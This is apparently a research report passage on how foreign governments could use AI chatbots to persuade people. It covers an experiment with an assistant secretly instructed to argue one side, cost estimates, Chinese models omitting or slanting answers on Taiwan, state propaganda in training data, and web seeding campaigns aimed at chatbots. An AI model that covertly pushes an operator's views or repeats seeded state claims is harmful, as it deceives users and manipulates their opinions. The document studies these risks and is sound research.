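The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its plausible range is 0 to 0.07 SD, and the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect. The estimate of one percentage point is even less certain, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7 points.

People who never received the message account for only part of the gap between the two methods. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.068 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.51). That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a much weaker message than a long, detailed argument. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings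 had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. It was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to these groups, which depended on how people happened to use the assistant.

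A hidden instruction had more effect when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier pilot, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. They had told it to present social media as good for mental health to some users and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and undetectable after about nine weeks. The main obstacle to stealth persuasion was therefore that the subject did not come up, or came up only briefly. A government whose preferred subject is already in the news would have less of this problem.

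Users of the stealth version were slightly less willing (about 0.11 SD) than users of the ordinary assistant to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't trust it less or send it fewer messages during the eight weeks, but they were earning money for staying. An overt persuader would probably lose users faster. The researchers generated overt replies to 437 real user messages and compared them with the stealth replies, using a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs.

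Velez and colleagues list some limits of their experiment that made persuasion easier than normal and others that made it harder. It was easier because politicians in both parties had endorsed ideas similar to universal basic income, and the payments and home-page suggestions created more opportunities to persuade. It was harder because the instruction was deliberately restrained, with no persuasion training or biased sources behind it. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand and knew they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the effect was so small, which means nobody knows how long it lasted.

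### What people ask chatbots about

The most detailed figures on political use come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data Anthropic released on conversations in April and May. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) covers other companies and countries, classifying 4.30 million conversations from three public collections covering 2023 to 2025.

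| Conversations | Subject counted | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, United States, April–May 2026 | Politics and public record | about 0.5% |
| Claude, United States, a week in September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, United States, the same week | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, United States, Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | more than 5% |
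| Claude, United States, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Velez and colleagues' assistant, August–September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.7% |
| Several companies' chatbots, worldwide, 2023–25 | Government and public affairs, broadly defined | 3.9% |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions. Anthropic's 5.75% includes people researching public policy or navigating government services, and Zu's 3.9% includes people asking how a benefit works. Free Systems counted a narrow category that ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing, and put geopolitics in a separate category. A foreign government would care about geopolitics at least as much as elections.

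A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users over several months. If every user had ten conversations a week, each with a 5.75% chance of touching on politics, about 45% of users would have at least one such conversation in a week. With the 0.51% figure for elections and voting, about 5% would. The true shares must be lower, because some people discuss politics often and others never do.

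Zu reports that people in these conversations mostly asked for information, drafted text or worked through documents, and seldom stated an opinion. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations in Anthropic's September sample. An overt persuader needs someone willing to be argued with, and such people seem to be rare. Requests for facts are more common, and they give a slanted assistant a chance to influence people.

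Political use rises sharply around events. In the eight weeks to late September, elections hardly came up on Velez and colleagues' platform, but on Election Day they were the subject of more than one in twenty American conversations with Claude. The share of political conversations also rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, according to Free Systems. Zu found, however, that when the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election, Americans didn't bring up politics much more often, but they expressed more opinions, with more emotion and more extreme positions. Users in other countries showed no comparable change. This suggests that a foreign persuader would find the most opportunities during events in the listener's own country.

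Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. In the experiments, chatbots changed people's views most on subjects where opinions were unsettled, so these conversations may matter more than one would expect given how few there are.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Zu found that the share of conversations about politics differed several-fold between world regions, but the people in these collections had used particular free services or chosen to publish their conversations, so they aren't typical users. Politics appeared in 3.3% of conversations in the largest collection and in 18.7% of those that people had shared by link. Figures for ChatGPT are scarce too. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* counted roughly 650,000 prompts a week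 about Republicans or Democrats, and 40,000 about the midterms, in a panel covering several chatbots in August 2026. Between 70% and 85% of the people who sent these prompts used ChatGPT. Evertune sells this kind of data. Without a weekly total, its counts can't be converted into a share of all use.

The best international measure is of chatbot use for news. In an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, run by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, 10% had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Press Gazette reports that the figure was 16% among people under 35 and 7% among older people. It reached 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece, and did not rise in Britain or the United States. American state broadcasters reached a similar share of adults abroad in 2024, but the 10% covers all chatbots together, and most of them belong to private companies.

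### What it costs to start a conversation

A government that wants an overt conversation has to recruit people for it. Chen and colleagues, in work that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published in 2026, argue that estimates of AI's persuasive power should include this cost. Their calculation is simple:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to receive the message ÷ lasting effect on that person

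Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after a conversation about college tuition for illegal immigrants and was still up by about 5 points about a month later. The estimate is based on the 5-point effect, which means a campaign must hold 20 conversations to gain one supporter.

The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, and spent $199.74 to get 55 conversations. They ran another Meta campaign that offered people a dollar, and priced the same conversation on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. For comparison, they estimated the cost of an ordinary campaign video that YouTube viewers can't skip.

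| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Campaign video on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot's cost advantage depends heavily on the tiny effect assumed for the video. In the experiment, a human advocate's video had the same 5-point lasting effect as the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would survive outside an experiment. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for the video but assumed the chatbot's whole effect would survive. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any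 of the chatbots. The researchers also used campaign professionals' price of $50 per thousand views, while Google's range was $2.70 to $8.10. Google's prices would bring the video down to between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1% assumption.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may favor the chatbot, because in the transcripts people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than Prolific users were. Better models, however, could make chatbots more cost-effective. In later tests by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots immediately raised support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points. If the same proportion of that effect lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between about $31 and $47. These figures don't establish that a chatbot is cheaper than advertising.

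The limit on scale matters more for a government. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot. Showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. The researchers think this may be an upper bound, since a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations.

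At the prices they paid, that campaign would cost about $4 million, less than 1% of what Congress appropriated for American international broadcasting in 2026. Prices would probably rise at that scale, but money is not the main obstacle for a large state. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the invitation had a real conversation.

### The arithmetic for a whole population

Uptake is the proportion of a population that has a persuasive conversation. It equals the share of people reached times the share of those people who receive the message. The overt conversation about universal basic income raised support by 21 points, so an uptake of 1% would raise average support by 0.01 × 21, or 0.21 points, before any fading.

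The table shows the result for three levels of uptake, each alongside a real figure of about the same size. The later columns assume that about 40% of the effect remains after a month and 14% after five to ten months, as in British experiments on other topics.

| Uptake | A real figure of similar size | Immediate effect | After a month | After five to ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Voters who enrolled after an email from Velez and colleagues (0.09%) | 0.02 points | 0.01 points | 0.003 points |
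| 1% | People who saw a Meta advertisement and talked to the chatbot (0.9%) | 0.2 points | 0.08 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | People who used any chatbot for news in the past week (10%) | 2.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

In a country with 20 million adults, these immediate effects amount to about 4,200, 42,000 and 420,000 people.

An uptake of 0.1% or 1% is plausible for a chatbot that a foreign government promotes openly, though both real uptake figures involved universities and small payments. An uptake of 10% would be much harder to achieve, because everyone who gets news from a chatbot in a given week would have to have a persuasive conversation with one government's chatbot. Kao's generous estimate of the China Times website's effect in Taiwan was 1.7 points of the vote. A chatbot with a 21-point effect would need an uptake of about 8% to match it.

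Stealth persuasion requires a different calculation, because the one-point effect already includes the 40% of users who never encountered the message. If half of a country's adults used an assistant that a government secretly controlled, average support would rise by about half a point. An overt campaign would need an uptake of about 2.4% to have the same effect. According to surveys that Free Systems cites, about half of American adults use any chatbot, so in a country with similar usage the government would have to control every assistant.

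### Why 21 points is generous for a foreign government

Few Americans had firm views on universal basic income, whereas a foreign government usually wants to discuss more divisive subjects, such as a war or a border. The China Times worsened opinions of China among voters who distrusted Beijing, so the effect on some recipients could be negative.

The overt conversation was also better at turning people against universal basic income than at winning them over. It moved initial supporters by 0.42 SD and initial opponents by 0.22 SD. A government that wants foreigners to accept something they dislike has to persuade opponents. If the yes-or-no result shrank in proportion, 21 points would become about 13. Velez and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and it may not hold for other subjects.

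The people in the experiment also never learned that a government was behind the chatbot. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people that a chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the effect halved. Open sponsorship by a distrusted government might reduce the effect at least as much, though nobody has tested this.

The people who accept an invitation would also differ from the average citizen. The chatbot in the experiment always argued against what people believed, whereas a government's chatbot would attract many people who already agreed with it. Suppose that 1% of a population talks to the chatbot, that half of them already share its view, and that knowing the sponsor halves the effect on the rest to 10.5 points. The immediate gain would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 10.5, or about 0.05 points. That is a quarter of the figure in the table, and it would be lower still if some people reacted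 against the message.

### Growing use and close votes

These estimates describe how people used chatbots in 2025 and 2026, and use is growing. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of overall use of its products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before that year's American election. On Election Day 2026 the share in its consumer app was more than 5%. That figure covers one day rather than several weeks, and the earlier one included business customers, so the political share may not have risen much. But many more people now use these products. Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025 of roughly 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week. If only 0.5% of those messages concerned elections, that would be 90 million a week.

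Free Systems compares this with the long argument over Facebook, whose executives used to point out that political content made up only about 6% of what people saw. Critics replied that a small part of something so widely used could still shape elections, especially if it was the part people remembered. The comparison has some force, but a small share of a very large total can also mean that many people each exchange only a few messages, and scattered remarks did little in the field experiment.

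The people who raise politics with a chatbot may also be easier to persuade than Velez and colleagues expect. Some follow politics closely and have firm opinions, but others ask because they are unsure and would be more open to the answer. Requests for help with judicial races and ballot measures probably come from the unsure users. No published data show how many users are in each group.

Velez and colleagues warn that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. In Moldova's 2024 referendum on joining the European Union, just over 50.3% of voters said yes, so a shift of about 0.35 points would have reversed the result. At 21 points per recipient, reversing it would have taken conversations with about 1.7% of voters, or twice as many if the effect were half as large. Those conversations would have to happen in the last few weeks before the vote, or the effect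 would fade, but people are also most likely to bring up politics then.

A campaign can't choose in advance which votes will be that close, and the other side can run a chatbot too. It would also be very hard to tell afterwards whether the campaign had worked. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, many times larger than the shift that decided the result in this example, so neither the government behind the chatbot nor the country it targeted could detect the effect by polling.

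## How a state can get into the conversation

A chatbot that a foreign government promotes openly will probably hold persuasive conversations with at most 1% of a population. To reach more people, the government can try to influence assistants that people already use, or hide its role in the conversation. AI offers ways around the low reach, distrust and visible sponsorship that limited foreign broadcasters, but each has drawbacks.

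Researchers have fairly good evidence about the answers people receive, because they have tested what dozens of assistants say about governments and their claims. Hardly anyone has tested whether those answers change opinions.

### A chatbot under the state's own name

A government or its broadcaster could offer a chatbot on its own website, either to answer questions using its news reports or to argue for its policies. This option gives the sponsor the most control, because it writes the system prompt and chooses the sources. But the chatbot would carry the sponsor's name, and the sponsor would still have to find users.

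A broadcaster with a large audience would start from a better position than the university researchers who recruited strangers by email and advertisement. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reached 16.3% of adults in Kosovo in 2024. If one in ten of them had an openly persuasive conversation with the station's chatbot, that would be about 1.6% of adults. An effect of 21 points per person would then raise national support by about 0.3 points. The real gain would be smaller, since many of the station's users probably agree with it already.

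A broadcaster's good reputation might make people more willing to listen to its chatbot. To keep that reputation, the broadcaster would have to limit the chatbot to claims its editors could defend, which would make the chatbot somewhat less persuasive. No published experiment appears to have measured how a state broadcaster's chatbot affects opinion abroad.

### Models that the state's companies supply

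People choose assistants such as DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen because they are cheap or good at the job, so the Chinese government doesn't have to attract users with politics. It influences the models through regulation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites Chinese rules that require companies to filter content and prohibit anything that "endangers national security", which in Beijing's view includes discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty.

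A model can help its government by leaving things out or by making the government's case. Audits often count both as failures, but the two are likely to affect opinion differently. A refusal tells people nothing new and may send them to another source, whereas an argument might persuade them.

There is clear evidence of omission. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country, the service returned an error message, which suggests that a filter had stopped the question before it reached the model. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in the Harvard Misinformation Review, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek writes out before it answers. When DeepSeek was asked to rate Xi Jinping, its reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and its final answers left them out. Models from outside China hold back too. A study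 reported in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) found that major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

A model that avoids a subject can still help a government by leaving people's mistakes uncorrected. Many participants in the 19-country experiment, for example, thought that China was a democracy.

Chinese models also state Beijing's position outright. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, in both Chinese and English. A model passed a question if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided a list of phrases that Ko associates with Chinese propaganda. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed every question in both languages, and Qwen3 Max called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages.

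Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the test measures agreement with Taipei more than neutrality. Even an answer that only explained Beijing's "One China principle" would fail for using the phrase. All six Chinese models failed the test as a whole, but that means little because 15 of the 17 models did. The scores are more useful, since the Chinese models passed between none and six questions in each language, while seven of the ten American models passed at least eight in both.

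Three of the Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and Ko suggests that their developers may have tuned them to promote Beijing's views to foreigners. The evidence for such tuning is thin. The largest gap was DeepSeek Chat's, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. With so few questions, a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in eight, according to an exact statistical test. Ko wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan but not in mainland China, and this may have prompted answers closer to Taiwan's view.

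*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern across languages. The team, most of whom work at Taiwan AI Labs, turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names or places, such as what corporate downsizing does to society. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and had another model label any answer that contained Chinese state propaganda. The label went to 82 of DeepSeek's 1,200 answers in Simplified Chinese and only one of its English answers.

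The American model's answers in Simplified Chinese received the label 58 times, so the language of the question mattered more than who had built the model. But criticism of the United States appeared in 5% of DeepSeek's answers in Simplified Chinese and in none of the American model's answers.

A third kind of test uses false stories that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts have spread. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten of these stories in July 2026. The figures below cover the kind of questions ordinary users might ask.

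| Model and test | What the researchers counted | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, general questions (Huang and colleagues) | Answers containing propaganda | 0.1% | 6.8% in Simplified, 2.4% in Traditional |
| o3-mini-high, the same questions (Huang and colleagues) | Answers containing propaganda | 0.2% | 4.8% in Simplified, 1.6% in Traditional |
| DeepSeek, pro-China false stories (Lin and Blachez) | Answers repeating the story | 30% | 50% |
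| All 11 chatbots, the same stories (Lin and Blachez) | Answers repeating the story | 24% | 33% |
| DeepSeek Chat, Taiwan's status (Ko) | Questions failed | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2, Taiwan's status (Ko) | Questions failed | none | none |

The results differ mainly because the studies used different questions. When someone asks about Taiwan directly, Chinese models mostly take Beijing's side or refuse to answer. On other subjects, at least in English, DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever volunteered Beijing's view, so a foreigner who uses such a model for recipes and computer code would see little of it. NewsGuard's comparison of individual chatbots is weak because each received only 20 ordinary questions per language. DeepSeek's 30% and 50% therefore represent six and ten answers. In a later NewsGuard test, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, according to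 Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). Because a refusal can count as a failure to debunk, this figure combines withholding information with arguing Beijing's case.

The Harvard Misinformation Review audit also had mixed results. The researchers asked four models to rate six world leaders on the economy, foreign policy, human rights and the environment. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin higher than the American and French models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. It rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the countries and organisations in the test. The researchers think DeepSeek absorbed Western views from its largely English training data, and that rules its developers added moved its answers partway back towards Beijing's views.

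They also found that GPT and DeepSeek agreed more readily with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated highly. The models accepted damaging falsehoods less readily, and DeepSeek suppressed those about both Xi and Macron. A government that wants to look good may therefore get more help from a chatbot than one that wants to make its rivals look bad.

Newer Chinese models may be less balanced. Messing, a political scientist, compared nine current models in 2026 and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

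This approach gives a state reach that its broadcasters never had, and a Chinese label alone doesn't seem to make a chatbot less persuasive. But the state loses some control, because anyone can modify a model once its developer releases it for download. Ko notes that the search company Perplexity has offered a version of DeepSeek with fewer filters. Such changes don't always remove the slant, because Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's censorship carried over into models trained on its answers.

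Nobody appears to have measured whether using a Chinese model changes what foreigners think of China. The closest evidence is an American experiment by Potter and colleagues (2024), described by Huang and colleagues. Undecided voters' political support shifted by 3.9 percentage points after five exchanges with ChatGPT, which leaned towards the Democrats. This suggests that a model's slant can move opinion even when the model isn't told to persuade, but the participants were discussing politics, which users seldom do with chatbots.

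### Sources that other companies' assistants cite

Where people use an American company's assistant, a foreign state can influence it only through the text its developers trained it on and the web pages it may find by searching during a conversation.

FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and 52% of the answers cited a state-aligned source. The written report gives the figure as 57%, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). Bodnar's team at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots neutral, biased and malicious questions in five languages, on five topics related to the war in Ukraine. About one answer in five cited Russian state media. ChatGPT performed worst, while Gemini often warned people to consult reputable sources.

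These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often people read state outlets. Carragher's *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared chatbots' citations with web traffic for news sites around the world. When the questions were mostly in English, chatbots cited state-controlled outlets no more than their traffic would predict, and Copilot cited them about half as much. When people asked in their own country's language, chatbots cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic.

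Chatbots cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to the outlets' traffic, and commercial outlets only 61% as often as traffic would predict, so that ratio doesn't mean that the chatbots favoured the state. This fits FDD's explanation that state media fill the gap left by newspapers that chatbots can't read. The evidence is limited, because a separate test that compared countries found no clear preference, and Carragher treats the results as hypotheses for further research.

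The people in this comparison asked questions in their own country and received links to its outlets, so the results mainly concern a government's influence on its own citizens. A government could gain influence abroad where people speak its language, as many do in Kazakhstan or Taiwan. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Chinese produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. Bodnar found that language made no clear difference for questions about Ukraine, perhaps because Russia publishes its version of the war in so many languages.

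A citation brings a state outlet few extra readers, because people click on only about one in twenty of the links in AI answers, according to an estimate Carragher cites. The influence therefore has to come from the answer itself, which the state doesn't write. Democracies' public broadcasters may have less of this influence, because chatbots cited them less than their traffic would predict in most of the 15 countries with enough data. Paywalls can't be the reason, since these broadcasters seldom charge readers, but some may block AI companies' software.

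Source seeding is a deliberate attempt to put the state's version into those answers. The Russian Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard told Axios that the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers. FDD says the network operates in over 80 countries through locally branded sites, which hide where the material comes from. Bodnar thinks seeding works best where there is little good news coverage to compete with it.

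He also finds evidence of intent in remarks by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who now lives in Russia and runs the CopyCop sites. At a round table in 2025, Dougan complained that the AI models he used to write articles had too much Western bias and said they needed training from the Russian perspective.

### State text in the training data

A state can also influence an assistant without planning to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how text that the Chinese government had written or selected reaches Western models. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and nearly 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text that developers use to train models.

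More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched official wording. That is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the person or body. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording had already spread to other websites.

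Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the articles were in the models' training data.

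Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, a small model that anyone can download. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model retrained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democratic country. Training on ordinary Chinese web text or other state-controlled news shifted the answers less.

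The researchers then compared how GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which language, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. On subjects unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, the level expected by chance. The researchers also used an AI judge to extend the test to 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. In countries with little press freedom, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government when the questions were in the local language than in English.

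None of these tests proves the connection on its own, since people writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people writing in English. The Llama experiment helps, because government scripts had a stronger effect than other news on similar events, but companies train their models on far more text than the experiment used. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately. Messing, a co-author, reran the tests on newer models and found the same pattern, with the newer models completing the state phrases much more often than older ones did.

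The main limitation for persuading foreigners is that the effect is strongest in the government's own language. Retraining Llama on Chinese propaganda scripts also shifted its answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, but the effect was smaller in Korean and in languages with less in common with Chinese. Most Kenyans or Brazilians wouldn't use a chatbot in Chinese, so the propaganda Beijing writes for its own citizens should affect them less than it affects Chinese speakers in Taiwan or Singapore.

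### How often assistants repeat false claims

A cited source or a friendly tone matters less if the assistant corrects the government's claims. In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested whether six popular chatbots would do so, using 15 false stories from China, Iran and Russia. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

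The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot pointed out that the question's premise was false.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also found that chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the summaries did so more often. The summaries may reach more people, because people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful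 context.

NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-linked sites about as often as search results did, whereas FDD found that Google's results contained less propaganda than chatbots' answers. FDD asked about whole conflicts and NPR about individual false stories, so both findings may be right. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story. This suggests that the sources affect whether a chatbot debunks a story, though unreliable sources may also be more common for stories that few others have covered.

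NPR tested stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the non-profit Global Disinformation Index instead asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream news had barely covered. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its 128 answers. Of the claims they repeated, Mistral presented 48% as true and Claude 28%, so about a third of Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's stated a contested or false claim as fact.

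One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes. Claude reported the claim but said it had found only Russian state sources for it. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, the answers ranged from stating the claim as fact to reporting no evidence for it. A government that plants a story therefore can't be sure how a chatbot will present it to a particular person.

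The NPR and GDI results are therefore consistent. Assistants usually correct state falsehoods when reliable reporting exists, and often repeat them when it doesn't. A working paper by Morgan Wack, which NPR describes, also found that AI tools were less accurate where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The same mechanism explains why the 11 chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated 35% of false stories about Taiwan but 20% of those about Western countries, since the international press covers Taiwan's local news less.

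State broadcasting has a new use, because a broadcaster that reports on a neglected country supplies text that assistants can find, even if few people read the original. When a government closes a language service, as the United States has done at Voice of America, its rivals may supply a larger share of the available text. Nobody seems to have tested this.

However, few people ask about subjects that hardly anyone has covered, so the seeded answers that work best may also have the smallest audience. Even a better-known story would reach few people. Suppose that 10% of adults use a chatbot for news in a given week, a tenth of them ask about the story, and a quarter of the answers repeat it. Then 0.25% of adults would receive the false version. If it moved them by seven points, as a short persuasive text did in Britain, average opinion would shift by less than 0.02 points. The total could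 be larger, since a government can seed many stories and people ask questions every week, but matching the effect of a popular newspaper would take a great deal of repetition.

Seeding the web avoids the broadcaster's problems of reach, distrust and an obvious sponsor, but answers that repeat the government's claims often include a correction. Nobody appears to have measured the opinions of people who received seeded answers. The eight-week experiment with a stealthy assistant tested an instruction from the operator, which a foreign government seeding the web would not control, and even that barely changed opinions.

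### Fake accounts and websites run with AI

A government can also use AI to run covert accounts and websites. FDD's Leah Siskind described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to review its campaign to influence an election in Japan. The operation also posed as American officials to intimidate critics of China in the United States. Russian operators use AI to write articles, as DC Weekly did. According to Bodnar, AI also helps campaigns vary the text they post from many accounts and produce it quickly in several languages.

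These methods hide the sponsor but don't provide an audience. The first foreign operations that OpenAI reported reached almost nobody. An account that talks privately with each person it contacts might do better than one that only posts, though few voters replied when an American campaign's chatbot texted them. No published study appears to have measured how an AI-run state campaign affected the public it targeted.

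Covert material can sometimes reach readers through assistants. When NewsGuard asked about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Copilot cited AmigoNews to support the false claim that eight million people had signed it. France's agency for detecting foreign interference had identified AmigoNews as one of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees. Bodnar also found that Grok drew on posts by pro-Russian influencers on X, which his team left out of its count of state sources. Pro-Russian websites spread a video imitating the French magazine Le Point, with the claim that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. When NPR asked about the story, Meta's assistant attributed it to the real magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

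## Safeguards and what each can be expected to do

To limit foreign persuasion by chatbot, governments and AI companies can lower the share of people an operator reaches, the share who receive its message, or the effect on those who do. No safeguard targets how long the effect lasts, because most of it fades on its own.

### Disclosure of the sponsor

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938, covers people who work for foreign clients and try to influence American officials or the American public on policy. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days, file their contracts, and label the material they distribute with the client's name. They can still argue whatever they like. Disclosure is supposed to make an argument less persuasive by giving people a reason to doubt it.

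An Israeli campaign shows how this works when the target is a chatbot. In August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, the contract promised websites that would produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The firm set up at least 11 sites, including a law blog and two fact-checking pages. Each looks independent but carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. The fee began at $1.5 million a month, and a filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, a total of $31.5 million for that period.

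Journalists found most of this in public records, but exposing an earlier Israeli campaign took more work. In 2024 an Israeli watchdog, FakeReporter, traced five websites to STOIC, a consulting firm, and The New York Times reported that an Israeli ministry was paying the firm $2 million to influence Democrats in Congress, according to Michigan Public (2024).

Chatbot users benefit less from the disclosure. Most of the Clock Tower X sites get a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), so hardly anyone reads the notice at the bottom of the page. People who get the sites' content through a chatbot depend on the chatbot to mention it. When Drop Site News asked five assistants for the latest news from one of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsor, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. Perplexity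 also answered "Yes" when asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source.

Other reporters could not get chatbots to cite the sites. The Washington Examiner tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT search using wording from one site also cited none of them. Parscale's team told Axios that it was succeeding but gave no data.

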